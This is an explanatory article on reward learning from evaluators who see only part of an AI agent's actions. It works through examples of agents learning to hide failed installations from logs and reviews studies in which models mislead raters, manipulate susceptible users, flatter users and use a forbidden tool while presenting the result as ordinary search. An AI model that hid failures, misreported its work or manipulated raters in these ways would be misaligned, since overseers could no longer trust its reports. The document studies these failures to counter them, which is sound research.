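# Learning rewards from evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

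## Why ratings based on a partial view reward misleading behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it. An evaluator, either a person or a model standing in for one, chooses the better of two samples of behavior. A learning algorithm then uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores new behavior roughly as the evaluator would. Further training adjusts the AI system until it earns high scores. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all trained chatbots this way.

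Learning rewards from ratings assumes that evaluators know what they are judging. They mostly do when rating a short answer to a simple question. But an AI agent that repairs software or researches a question may run hundreds of commands, and the evaluator often reads only a log or a closing summary. Anything the evaluator doesn't see affects the rating only through the evaluator's guesses about it. Training on such ratings favors behavior that looks good to the evaluator, even when it isn't good, so the AI system can learn to mislead.

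Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) defined the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They cite a 2017 case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. Researchers have since worked on several remedies: interpreting each rating based on what the evaluator believed, showing evaluators more of what the AI did, checking selected cases in full, and rewarding outcomes measured later. Judging these remedies requires knowing exactly how a partial view distorts training.

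### From choices to rewards

A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one episode of an agent's behavior, including states that the evaluator never sees. Its return, written G, is its total value by the evaluator's own values. RLHF usually assumes the Boltzmann model of choice, under which an evaluator who sees everything prefers trajectory s to trajectory s′ with probability

P(s over s′) = σ(β · [G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

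The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in returns into a probability. The positive number β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. With β = 1, the evaluator picks each of two equally valued trajectories 50% of the time. If one trajectory's return is higher by 1 point, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5 points, 99% of the time.

The noise in these choices is useful because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns. Enough comparisons therefore determine the return of every trajectory up to a shared constant, which does not change which behavior is best. With unlimited data, an evaluator who sees everything supplies all the information training needs.

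Suppose instead that the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The evaluator then forms a belief about what happened. Write B(s | o) for the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory s after seeing o. A table of these probabilities, with one row for each observation and one column for each trajectory, is the belief matrix B, the simplest kind of belief model. Every row sums to 1, but nothing requires the beliefs to be accurate, or even rational. The value that the evaluator expects on seeing o is the average return under that belief:

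(B·G)(o) = the sum, over all trajectories s, of B(s | o) · G(s).

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compare observations by the same sigmoid rule as before, now applied to these expected values. Real people choose less consistently, so Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive from this assumption.

Ordinary RLHF leaves the belief out. It fits a reward as if the evaluator had seen everything, which is naive reward inference. When each trajectory s produces exactly one observation, O(s), and comparisons are unlimited, the result is not G but the observation return:

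G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)), again up to an added constant.

Two trajectories that produce the same log get the same score, whatever else happened in them. This is also true of direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) derives the observation return from a more general theory of evaluators and treats it as an instance of the error that belief-aware reward inference is meant to correct.

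### An agent that installs software

An example from Lang and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. An agent has to set up a computer for calculations on its graphics card. It installs the drivers first, which always succeeds, and must then decide what to do about CUDA, Nvidia's software for such calculations. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent has three options:

- It can quit. The return is 1, for the drivers alone.
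- It can install CUDA with errors logged. The return is 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails.
- It can install CUDA with a short addition to the command that discards error messages. The return is again 11 on success, but −5 on failure, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures and charges one extra point for them.

A successful installation shows up in the log either way, but when a failure is hidden, the log ends after the drivers, just as it does when the agent quits. An evaluator who sees such a log assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure and 1 − p_H to the agent having quit. The evaluator therefore values the log at (1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−5) = 1 − 6p_H.

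Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and p_H is 0.5. The true expected reward is 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−4) = 3.5 for logging errors and 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−5) = 3.0 for hiding them. But the evaluator values the quiet log after a hidden failure at −2 instead of −5, so hiding errors appears to earn 0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · (−2) = 4.5. Naive reward inference learns these apparent values, and training on them produces an agent that hides its errors.

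| What the agent does after the drivers | True value (success 0.5) | Apparent value (p_H = 0.5) | True value (success 0.1) | Apparent value (p_H = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quits | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The agent learns to log errors rather than hide them only if the evaluator's probability that a quiet log conceals a failure, p_H, is above 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure therefore still trains the agent to conceal failures. Hiding and logging lead to different logs only when the installation fails, so the agent learns to hide errors if the evaluator rates a quiet log above a visible failure. A visible failure is worth −4 and a quiet log is worth 1 − 6p_H, which are equal when p_H = 5/6. The chance of success doesn't affect this threshold,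 provided that failure is possible. In general, if the evaluator subtracts r extra points for a hidden failure, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), with r = 1 in this example, so a larger penalty deters hiding at a lower level of suspicion.

Lang and colleagues checked the calculation by simulation. They generated a synthetic evaluator's choices, fitted a reward to them in the usual way, and computed the best behavior under that reward. They fixed the success rate at one half and varied r and p_H. The agent switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts.

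Making the evaluator more suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose that the installation succeeds only one time in ten and that p_H is 0.9. Quitting is now the right choice, with a true value of 1 compared with −2.5 for an installation with errors logged. But quitting leaves a quiet log, which the suspicious evaluator values at 1 − 6 · 0.9 = −4.4, while it correctly values the installation with logged errors at −2.5. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure removes the evaluator's suspicion and so gets a higher rating than quitting.

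No value of p_H fixes the problem in this case. Quitting is best whenever the chance of success is below one third. But as long as success is possible, installing with errors hidden looks better than quitting, because a failure leaves the same quiet log as quitting and a success earns visible credit. The agent ends up hiding its failures if the evaluator is trusting, or making pointless attempts if the evaluator is suspicious.

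### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define both failures through the evaluator's errors. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which the observation return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the observation return, or zero. Averaging each error over the trajectories that a policy produces (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions) gives two numbers for the policy as a whole. The definitions compare the policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

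- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and its expected observation return is higher too.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its expected true return is lower too.

The agent that hides errors meets the definition of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, or 1.5 points per attempt on average when half the attempts fail, but doesn't overrate the agent that logs its errors. The agent that attempts the doomed installation meets the definition of overjustification. Quitting would look 5.4 points worse than it is. Attempting the installation avoids that underestimate but loses 3.5 points of real value. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting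 documenting last week's work in detail, which informs the adviser better but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition requires intent. An agent can inflate its ratings without any representation of the evaluator, because training reinforces whatever behavior produces better-looking logs.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Each trajectory must produce exactly one observation, and training must find a policy that has the highest possible expected observation return but is not truly optimal. The result compares this policy with a truly optimal one that does not tie with it for the highest expected observation return.

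The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals the expected observation return minus the expected true return. Moving from the truly best policy to the trained one raises the observation return and lowers the true return, so the difference between them grows. That requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. In the installer example with even odds, hiding errors raises the observation return by 1.0 and lowers the true return by 0.5, which together equal the 1.5-point increase in overestimation. The condition about ties is needed because deceptive inflation requires a strict gain in observation return.

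Both failures can occur together. In a companion example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log shows no message when NumPy installs correctly. If the evaluator is 90% confident that no message means success, the agent learns to stop after installing Python and gets credit for work it never attempted. This is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, because the agent avoids the slight underestimate that honest work would have received and gives up real value by doing so. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, the agent learns to print long progress messages that the evaluator would rather not read.

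The theorem does not quantify the loss, and a misled evaluator is not in itself proof of a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overrates the best available policy, and others in which the evaluator underrates a policy that is far from the best.

The gap arises because training changes the policy while the evaluator's belief stays the same. Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned about it perfectly, the expected observation return would equal the expected true return. An evaluator who knew that the agent always installs with errors hidden would read every quiet log as a failure, and would therefore rate hiding at its true value of 3.0. Evaluators lack that knowledge, especially during training, when the policy keeps changing.

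### Evidence from language models

The mathematics gives the direction in which training pushes real systems, but not how far they move. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on human evaluators. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, small by the standards of the time, on tasks with known answers. One model read long passages from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

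The training rewards imitated human judgment. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models separately. One was task-specific and fitted to people's ratings of answers and arguments, and the other was general and fitted to user preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

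The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per dataset. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. In this experiment, the evaluators had a partial view because they were short of time, not because part of the computer was hidden from them.

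| Setting in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained model invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. On the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect but passed the tests evaluators thought of. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but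 often failed on the evaluator's first try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

These numbers have often been cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but a re-examination of the code has weakened that evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the reading task the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. The language model received passages cut so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer, so it could hardly have learned to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues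 retrained it in the original setup, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* then reran the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer climbed while accuracy fell. In a reply printed with the critique's forum version, the original team said that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the passage to mimic evaluators who have no time to read it.

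In the theory's terms, a reward model without the passage is an evaluator with almost nothing to observe, and a model trained against it should learn to sound right. The original result may therefore still illustrate the effect of a very poor view, but it is weak evidence about RLHF as competent developers practice it. Even its value as an illustration is uncertain, because when Chandna and colleagues truncated the passages again but kept the newer base model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Truncation also affected roughly a third of the programming prompts, which puts the programming figures in doubt, but Chandna and colleagues did not refute them, since they neither retrained the programming model nor repeated the human study.

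Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish paid evaluators from ordinary users, whose ratings have a worse record. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. Gains with simulated audiences can carry over to real people. In a comparison that measured appeal rather than honesty, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that people preferred sales text from a model trained on simulated customers to text from the untrained model in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, a modest but statistically clear margin.

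In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift, although several other changes contributed. Internal evaluations and trials with a small group of users both looked good. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. Users had read the full replies they rated, but they could not see whether the advice was sound. The same gap appears in the shopping-assistant experiments in Liang and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), where the harm comes after the conversation has ended.

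*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer kind of training, in which an automated grader does most of the evaluating. The researchers had access to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, and the other said that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The theory of partial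 observation doesn't require an agent that thinks about its evaluator, but this run was producing one. Such an agent can deliberately look for gaps in what the evaluator sees.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the analysis by Lang and colleagues and reports the experiment closest to the theory. The researchers gave three small language models questions to answer by searching, along with a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers, and rewarded only success at the task. The models used the forbidden tool in less than 1% of cases before training and more than 99% after training. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. In 5–15% of cases, they also presented the result as the product of an ordinary search.

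Results were more mixed in the study's other two environments. In role-playing conversations about the agent's own mistakes or hidden motives, training on a reward model's scores raised the rate of deception slightly for one model, from 88% to 93%, but lowered it for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. In a simulated web shop, use of restricted tools fell to about once per episode, though almost no purchase succeeded without them. The effect was clearest in the search environment, probably because the forbidden tool directly raised the score and the reward ignored how the agent found its answer. This may also be why the agent didn't disguise most of its cheating, since it had little to gain by lying about it.

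## Reading a rating through what the evaluator believed

Naive reward inference treats a rating of a log as a rating of everything the agent did. Belief-aware reward inference treats it as a rating of what the evaluator believed the agent did. If an evaluator thinks a quiet log is equally likely to mean that the agent quit or that it hid a failure, the rating applies to an even mixture of the two. A learner that knows the proportions can try to infer the value of each trajectory from the ratings of many such mixtures.

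Scott Emmons, a co-author of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gives an extreme example in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Suppose a faulty screen swaps red and blue. An evaluator who likes red will choose whatever looks red on the screen, which is really blue. Naive inference from these choices leads to the conclusion that the evaluator likes blue. A learner that accounts for the swap correctly infers from the same choices that the evaluator likes red.

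### Noise, irrationality and false beliefs

Other methods also correct for fallible evaluators, many by adjusting β, the number that sets how reliably an evaluator picks the better option. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability that a cognitive bias produced each choice. The higher the estimate, the lower the β for that choice, and the less the choice affects the learned reward. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, with three out of four training labels favoring the biased answer. The resulting models preferred biased answers less often than models trained without the adjustment.

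Discounting works there because some evaluators avoid a common fallacy, and their labels keep full weight while the others' lose it. A partial view leaves no such group, because every evaluator with the same log and the same suspicion has the same preference. In the installer example, an evaluator who is 50% suspicious values a quiet log at −2 and a visible failure at −4, so with β = 1 they prefer the quiet log 88% of the time. Lowering β makes this preference count for less, but it still favors hiding errors, and collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the 88%.

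Noise can also depend on what the evaluator notices. In Xing (2026), *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the strength of a preference equals the true difference in value multiplied by the evaluator's attention, plus a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. With almost no attention and no default, the evaluator picks each of two options about half the time, however much they differ in value, and ordinary RLHF assigns them about the same reward. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most evaluators choose correctly in every pair. But they attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C, so B's lead over C looks larger than A's, and the fitted reward ranks B above A.

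Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate values, attention and defaults, because many combinations of the three predict the same choices. Belief-aware inference has a similar limit. Ratings depend on beliefs and values only through the product B·G, so a learner cannot work out both from the ratings and must get B from another source.

Models of irrational choice change the rule that leads from values to choices. For instance, people often weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, or prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A learner that is given the rule can correct for it. Belief-aware inference keeps the ordinary rule and changes the options the evaluator is assumed to be choosing between. Lang and colleagues place their model within reward-rational choice, a 2020 framework in which a "grounding function" translates each option into what it means to the person choosing.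 In their model, the evaluator's belief is that function. The belief may be irrational, but even a perfectly rational evaluator misjudges a trajectory if the log omits the decisive fact.

The boundary is less clear for an evaluator who sees everything but cannot work out what it implies. Emmons told Filan that he had such cases in mind too. A chess program that searches more moves ahead than its opponent in effect sees a variable that its opponent cannot. A belief matrix could represent the opponent's ignorance of that variable, though the paper proves nothing specific to limited reasoning.

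### From comparisons to a policy

The algorithm starts from a set of comparisons, the logs that the evaluator saw, the belief matrix B and the reliability β. It then runs as follows:

1. Propose a reward R, which assigns a number to every state. The starting values can be arbitrary.
2. Compute the return of each trajectory by adding up the rewards of its states: G(s) = R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T). Later rewards may count for less, but in the examples here they count equally.
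3. Average the returns with B. This gives (B·G)(o), the value that an evaluator with this reward would expect on seeing log o.
4. Predict the comparisons. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers log o to log o′ is σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]).
5. Fit the reward by logistic regression. Adjust R so that the evaluator's actual choices become more probable, and repeat from step 2 until the predictions stop improving.
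6. Train a policy to maximize the recovered return G.

Naive inference skips step 3. The rest of the fitting procedure is standard, and the usual gradient methods still work because averaging with B is only a matrix multiplication. Step 6 changes the agent's incentives by rewarding it for what happened, including what the evaluator never saw. A hidden failure therefore lowers its reward by as much as the evaluator would have deducted had they known about it. This requires the training system to have access to the states hidden from the evaluator.

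An example from Lang and colleagues shows the correction in its simplest form. An agent can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 2. The evaluator sees only the report of a sensor that identifies the action correctly two times out of three. An evaluator who knows this, and who considers the actions equally likely beforehand, values a report of a at ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 2 = 0 and a report of b at ⅓ · (−1) + ⅔ · 2 = 1. From the evaluator's comparisons, the learner finds a gap of 1 point between the reports. Because each report has a one-third chance of being wrong, this gap is a third of the gap between the actions, so the learner infers a true gap of 3 points. This works even if the learner doesn't know which reports the evaluator received, provided it knows how often the sensor is wrong.

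### A test with a synthetic evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested the algorithm on the CUDA installer and the NumPy example. In the NumPy example, default logging prints only errors, while verbose logging also reports success at length. A silent success is worth 5 points more than having Python alone, a verbose success 4 more, and a failure 1 less. If half of all attempts succeed, the default installation adds 2 points on average and the verbose one adds 1.5, so installing with default logging is best.

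If an evaluator is 90% confident that a quiet log means a silent success, an agent that stops after Python gets 4.5 points it didn't earn. At 10% confidence, even a real silent success gets only 0.5 points, so verbose logging looks best.

The researchers calculated the exact probability that a synthetic evaluator would choose one trajectory over the other in each of the 28 possible pairs. They fitted one reward to these probabilities naively and another with the correct B, then computed the best policy for each. They ran each configuration ten times and got the same policy every time.

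| Example and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing a quiet log | Truly best | Naive inference | Belief-aware inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 50% hidden failure | Install, errors logged | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 90% hidden failure | Quit | Install, errors logged | Quit |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 90% silent success | Install, default logging | Stop after Python | Install, default logging |
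| NumPy, 0.5 | 10% silent success | Install, default logging | Install, verbose logging | Install, default logging |

Naive inference found the best policy in none of the four configurations, and belief-aware inference found it in three. Conditions were ideal because the learner had the evaluator's true beliefs and the exact choice probabilities, which real data only approximate. The test shows that the correction can work when its assumptions hold, but it did not measure how often they hold for human evaluators.

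In all three successes, the agent accepted a lower rating than it could have received. In the second CUDA configuration, the belief-aware agent quits, although the suspicious evaluator would have rated a pointless attempt higher. To the more doubtful NumPy evaluator, the default installation looks 2.25 points worse on average than it is. A developer who judged progress by evaluators' approval would see approval fall as the agent's behavior improved.

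Lang and colleagues attribute the one failure to information missing from the ratings. Their theory predicts the same gap for the second CUDA configuration. The algorithm still found the best policy there, but they attribute that success to luck. Several rewards fitted the evaluator's choices perfectly, and nothing in the procedure favored the true one.

### What remains undetermined when B is known

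The theorem behind this explanation assumes unlimited comparisons, a known B and an evaluator who follows the choice formula exactly. Under these conditions, another return function G̃ predicts all the same choices as the true return G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant, which as before makes no difference to the best behavior, and G′ belongs to the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. Any G′ other than zero can change which behavior is best.

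The first part of the expression, ker B, is the kernel of B, which contains every change to the returns that the evaluator's averaging cancels out. If an evaluator gives two trajectories equal probability after seeing a log, raising the return of one by 3 points and lowering the return of the other by 3 leaves the log's expected return unchanged. A change belongs to the kernel if it cancels like this for every log.

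The second part, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward can generate, where Γ is the operation in step 2 that adds up the rewards of a trajectory's states. Many return functions can't be generated this way. For example, if installing Python always adds the same state to a trajectory, it must contribute the same amount to the return whatever else the agent does. A change to the returns is ambiguous only if the averaging hides it and some reward can produce it.

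The proof uses the fact that comparisons of logs determine B·G up to a constant, just as full observation determines G up to a constant. Two returns with the same B·G differ by an element of the kernel of B, and since both returns come from rewards, their difference does too.

When each trajectory produces exactly one log, the kernel is nonzero whenever two trajectories share a log. If k trajectories share a log, and the evaluator considers only those k, the ratings fix one average and leave k − 1 values free. Recovering the full return then depends on the assumption that value is a sum of state rewards. This assumption does not help when each episode amounts to a single choice, as when one score covers a chatbot's whole reply, because every return function is then possible and the entire kernel is ambiguous.

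*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* extends the definition to evaluators who think in terms of features instead of whole trajectories, and notes that the ambiguity does not depend on the true return. Someone who knows B and the possible trajectories could therefore work out the ambiguity before collecting any ratings.

### Why one example has an ambiguity and the other has none

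In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent added the command that discards error messages. Both kinds of success are really worth 11. But if the evaluator considers them equally likely, the rating depends only on their average, so the ratings fit equally well if success with errors hidden is worth 21 and ordinary success is worth 1. The two kinds of success correspond to different states, so a reward can give them these values. An agent trained on that reward will hide its errors, even though the learner had a perfect model of the evaluator.

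A much smaller mistake in the learned rewards is enough to make hiding errors look better than logging them. With even odds of success, logging errors is truly worth 3.5 and hiding them 3.0. If the learner assigns 11.6 to success with errors hidden and 10.4 to ordinary success, it values hiding at 3.3 and logging at 3.2.

The learner also can't tell from the ratings how bad a hidden failure is compared with quitting, since both produce a quiet log. Using a simplified version of this case, Emmons explained to Filan that the evaluator can't give different feedback on two outcomes that look the same, so the learner can't find out which one the evaluator considers worse. He said the problem would go away if different observations led the evaluator to believe the outcomes were mixed in different proportions. If the proportions are always the same, more ratings don't help.

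The CUDA example illustrates his point, because two of its logs could conceal a failure. One log ends after the driver installation, either because the agent stopped there or because it tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error. The other is empty, either because the agent did nothing or because it tried to install CUDA without the drivers, which always fails, and hid the error. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is equally likely in both cases, so the ambiguity remains.

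Suppose instead that the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5 when the log ends after the drivers but only 0.2 when it is empty. The expected values are then −2 and −1.2. A visible failure is worth −4 with the drivers and −5 without them, so the drivers are worth 1 point. Without that point, the first log would be worth −3, which is 1.8 less than the second. Raising the suspected probability of a hidden failure by 0.3 therefore lowers the expected value by 1.8, so a hidden failure must be 6 points worse than doing nothing. The learner could infer this correct value even if the evaluator never knowingly saw a hidden failure, but the learner still couldn't tell the two kinds of success apart.

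The variation can also come from how long the agent is out of sight. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent passes out of sight into one of two hidden states. After an absence of one step, the evaluator gives the states probabilities p and 1 − p, and after two steps considers them equally likely. Unless p is one half, the ratings after short and long absences weight the two states differently, so together they determine the value of each.

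The NumPy example has no ambiguity at all. Only two trajectories share a log: the agent installs Python and stops, or it installs Python and then NumPy silently. The ratings of that log fix only an average of the two values, but ratings of other logs supply the missing information. Three other trajectories have logs of their own:

- The agent does nothing.
- It tries to install NumPy without Python and fails.
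- It installs Python and then fails to install NumPy.

Comparing the first two shows that a failure subtracts 1 point. Adding this point back to the third gives the value of installing Python and stopping there. An evaluator who is 90% confident of a silent success values the quiet log 4.5 points above stopping there, so a silent success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping, which is the last return the learner needed to recover.

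This reasoning depends on the assumption that a failed NumPy installation carries the same penalty whether or not Python is installed. If the evaluator minds the failure more when Python is installed, a sum of state rewards can represent that only if the two failures count as different states. Separating them would make the model more realistic, but it would also remove the comparison that resolved the ambiguity.

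The learner also needs ratings of behavior that no sensible agent would choose, such as installing NumPy without Python. The theorem assumes that every possible log appears in the comparisons. A developer who collects ratings only from a well-trained agent may never get the ratings the learner needs. Emmons made a related point to Filan about agents that stop to ask what the evaluator prefers. A belief-aware learner could apply the answer to other trajectories, whereas naive inference only records how well each trajectory was rated, including the one with the question in it.

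### When a perfect fit is worse than naive inference

An example in the appendix of Lang and colleagues' paper shows that belief-aware inference can do harm. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. The evaluator can recognize c but cannot tell a from b. Suppose a and b are each worth 1, c is worth 2, and the evaluator considers a and b equally likely when the agent takes one of them. Naive inference gives a and b their average value of 1 and c its value of 2, so the agent correctly chooses c.

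Belief-aware inference may produce the same values, but it may also produce 4 for a, −2 for b and 2 for c, since 4 and −2 also average to 1. These values predict every choice the evaluator would make, but an agent trained on them chooses a and loses a point. The error in the inferred value of a has no upper limit. In a similar example in the same appendix, some set of values that fits all the feedback ranks one of the two indistinguishable actions first, even if that action is actually the worst of the three.

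Naive inference succeeds here because it gives the same value to any two trajectories that look the same, and in this case they are equally good. This fails in the CUDA example, where it gives quitting the same value as hiding a failure.

Belief-aware inference often cannot rule out the naive answer. If each trajectory produces one log and the evaluator considers only trajectories that could have produced it, the observation return is the same for every trajectory the evaluator considers. Averaging it with B therefore changes nothing, and it predicts all the comparisons correctly. Only the requirement that returns come from state rewards can exclude it. That requirement excludes it in the NumPy example, where stopping would have to be worth more than Python's contribution allows, but not in the CUDA example with equal suspicion of both quiet logs. A belief-aware learner could fit the ratings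 perfectly and still learn the same reward as naive inference. In the second CUDA configuration, that reward favors the pointless attempt over quitting, so Lang and colleagues were right to call their success luck.

### Choosing among returns that fit

Since the ratings don't determine which compatible return is correct, a learner needs something else to choose between them. It could use prior assumptions about what evaluators value, such as that discarding error messages never makes an outcome better. Success with errors hidden could then be worth no more than ordinary success, and a hidden failure no more than a visible one. Logging errors would therefore always be at least as good as hiding them. The algorithm got this comparison wrong in the first CUDA configuration.

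Such assumptions must suit the task. The assumption that trajectories that look the same have the same value gives the right answer for the three actions but the wrong one for the installer. Even a learner with no stated assumptions has implicit ones, because its starting values and fitting procedure determine which of the compatible returns it reaches. Lang and colleagues leave open which learning methods tend to reach safe returns, and in which environments every compatible return would be safe.

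The other option is for the agent to avoid behavior whose value is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a version of this idea. Its experiments simulate three evaluators, one stable and accurate, one mildly misled by deceptive states, and one erratic. The agent discounts the reward of states where the evaluators' scores disagree.

Disagreement between evaluators is a poor guide to ambiguity, however, because evaluators who see the same log and hold the same beliefs and values will agree completely, no matter how many returns would explain their ratings. A cautious learner would have to compare the compatible returns and discount the trajectories on which they differ. This works well in the example with three actions. The agent chooses c because its value is the same in every compatible return, up to the harmless constant, while the values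 of a and b vary without limit.

In the CUDA example, unlimited caution leads to an absurd result. Quitting produces the same log as a hidden failure, and ordinary success produces the same log as success with errors hidden, so the worst case for almost every policy is arbitrarily bad. If the agent must commit to a single course of action, the only one whose value the ratings fully determine is trying to install CUDA without the drivers and with errors logged, which fails every time and is worth −5. To do better, a cautious learner needs limits on how good or bad the unseen outcomes could be, and those limits are again prior assumptions about the evaluator's values.

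## Where a model of the evaluator's beliefs could come from

So far, the learner has had the correct belief matrix B. For real evaluators, a developer would have to build B, and people rarely write down what they think an agent did. The developer could derive evaluators' beliefs from what they expect of the agent, ask them directly, fit a model to episodes whose truth is known, or have a language model play the evaluator. All of these methods need information beyond ordinary ratings, because a low rating can come from suspicion about what the agent did or from dislike of it.

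### Suspicion or dislike

In the installer example, a quiet log means that the agent either quit, which is worth 1, or hid a failure. Suppose an evaluator values the quiet log at −2. Two very different evaluators would do so:

- Strong suspicion, mild dislike: 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · (−3) = −2
- Weak suspicion, strong dislike: 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · (−11) = −2

A visible failure is worth −4, so the first evaluator would rather have failures hidden, and the second would much rather see them. More ratings of quiet logs won't show which of the two evaluators is giving them.

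Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's false beliefs and biases. For any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behavior, because one possible planner produces the behavior whatever the reward is. The theorem holds even if the learner knows the person's behavior completely, so observing more behavior can't help.

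A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and some of the shortest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from habit. In another, the person always picks the option they want least. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length with the reward reversed. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them.

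Belief-aware inference already makes one such assumption, that evaluators choose by the sigmoid rule, but it isn't enough. If B can contain any beliefs, a return function fits the ratings whenever its best and worst trajectories are at least as far apart in value as the best-rated and worst-rated logs. For each log, some belief that mixes good and bad trajectories then has the required average return.

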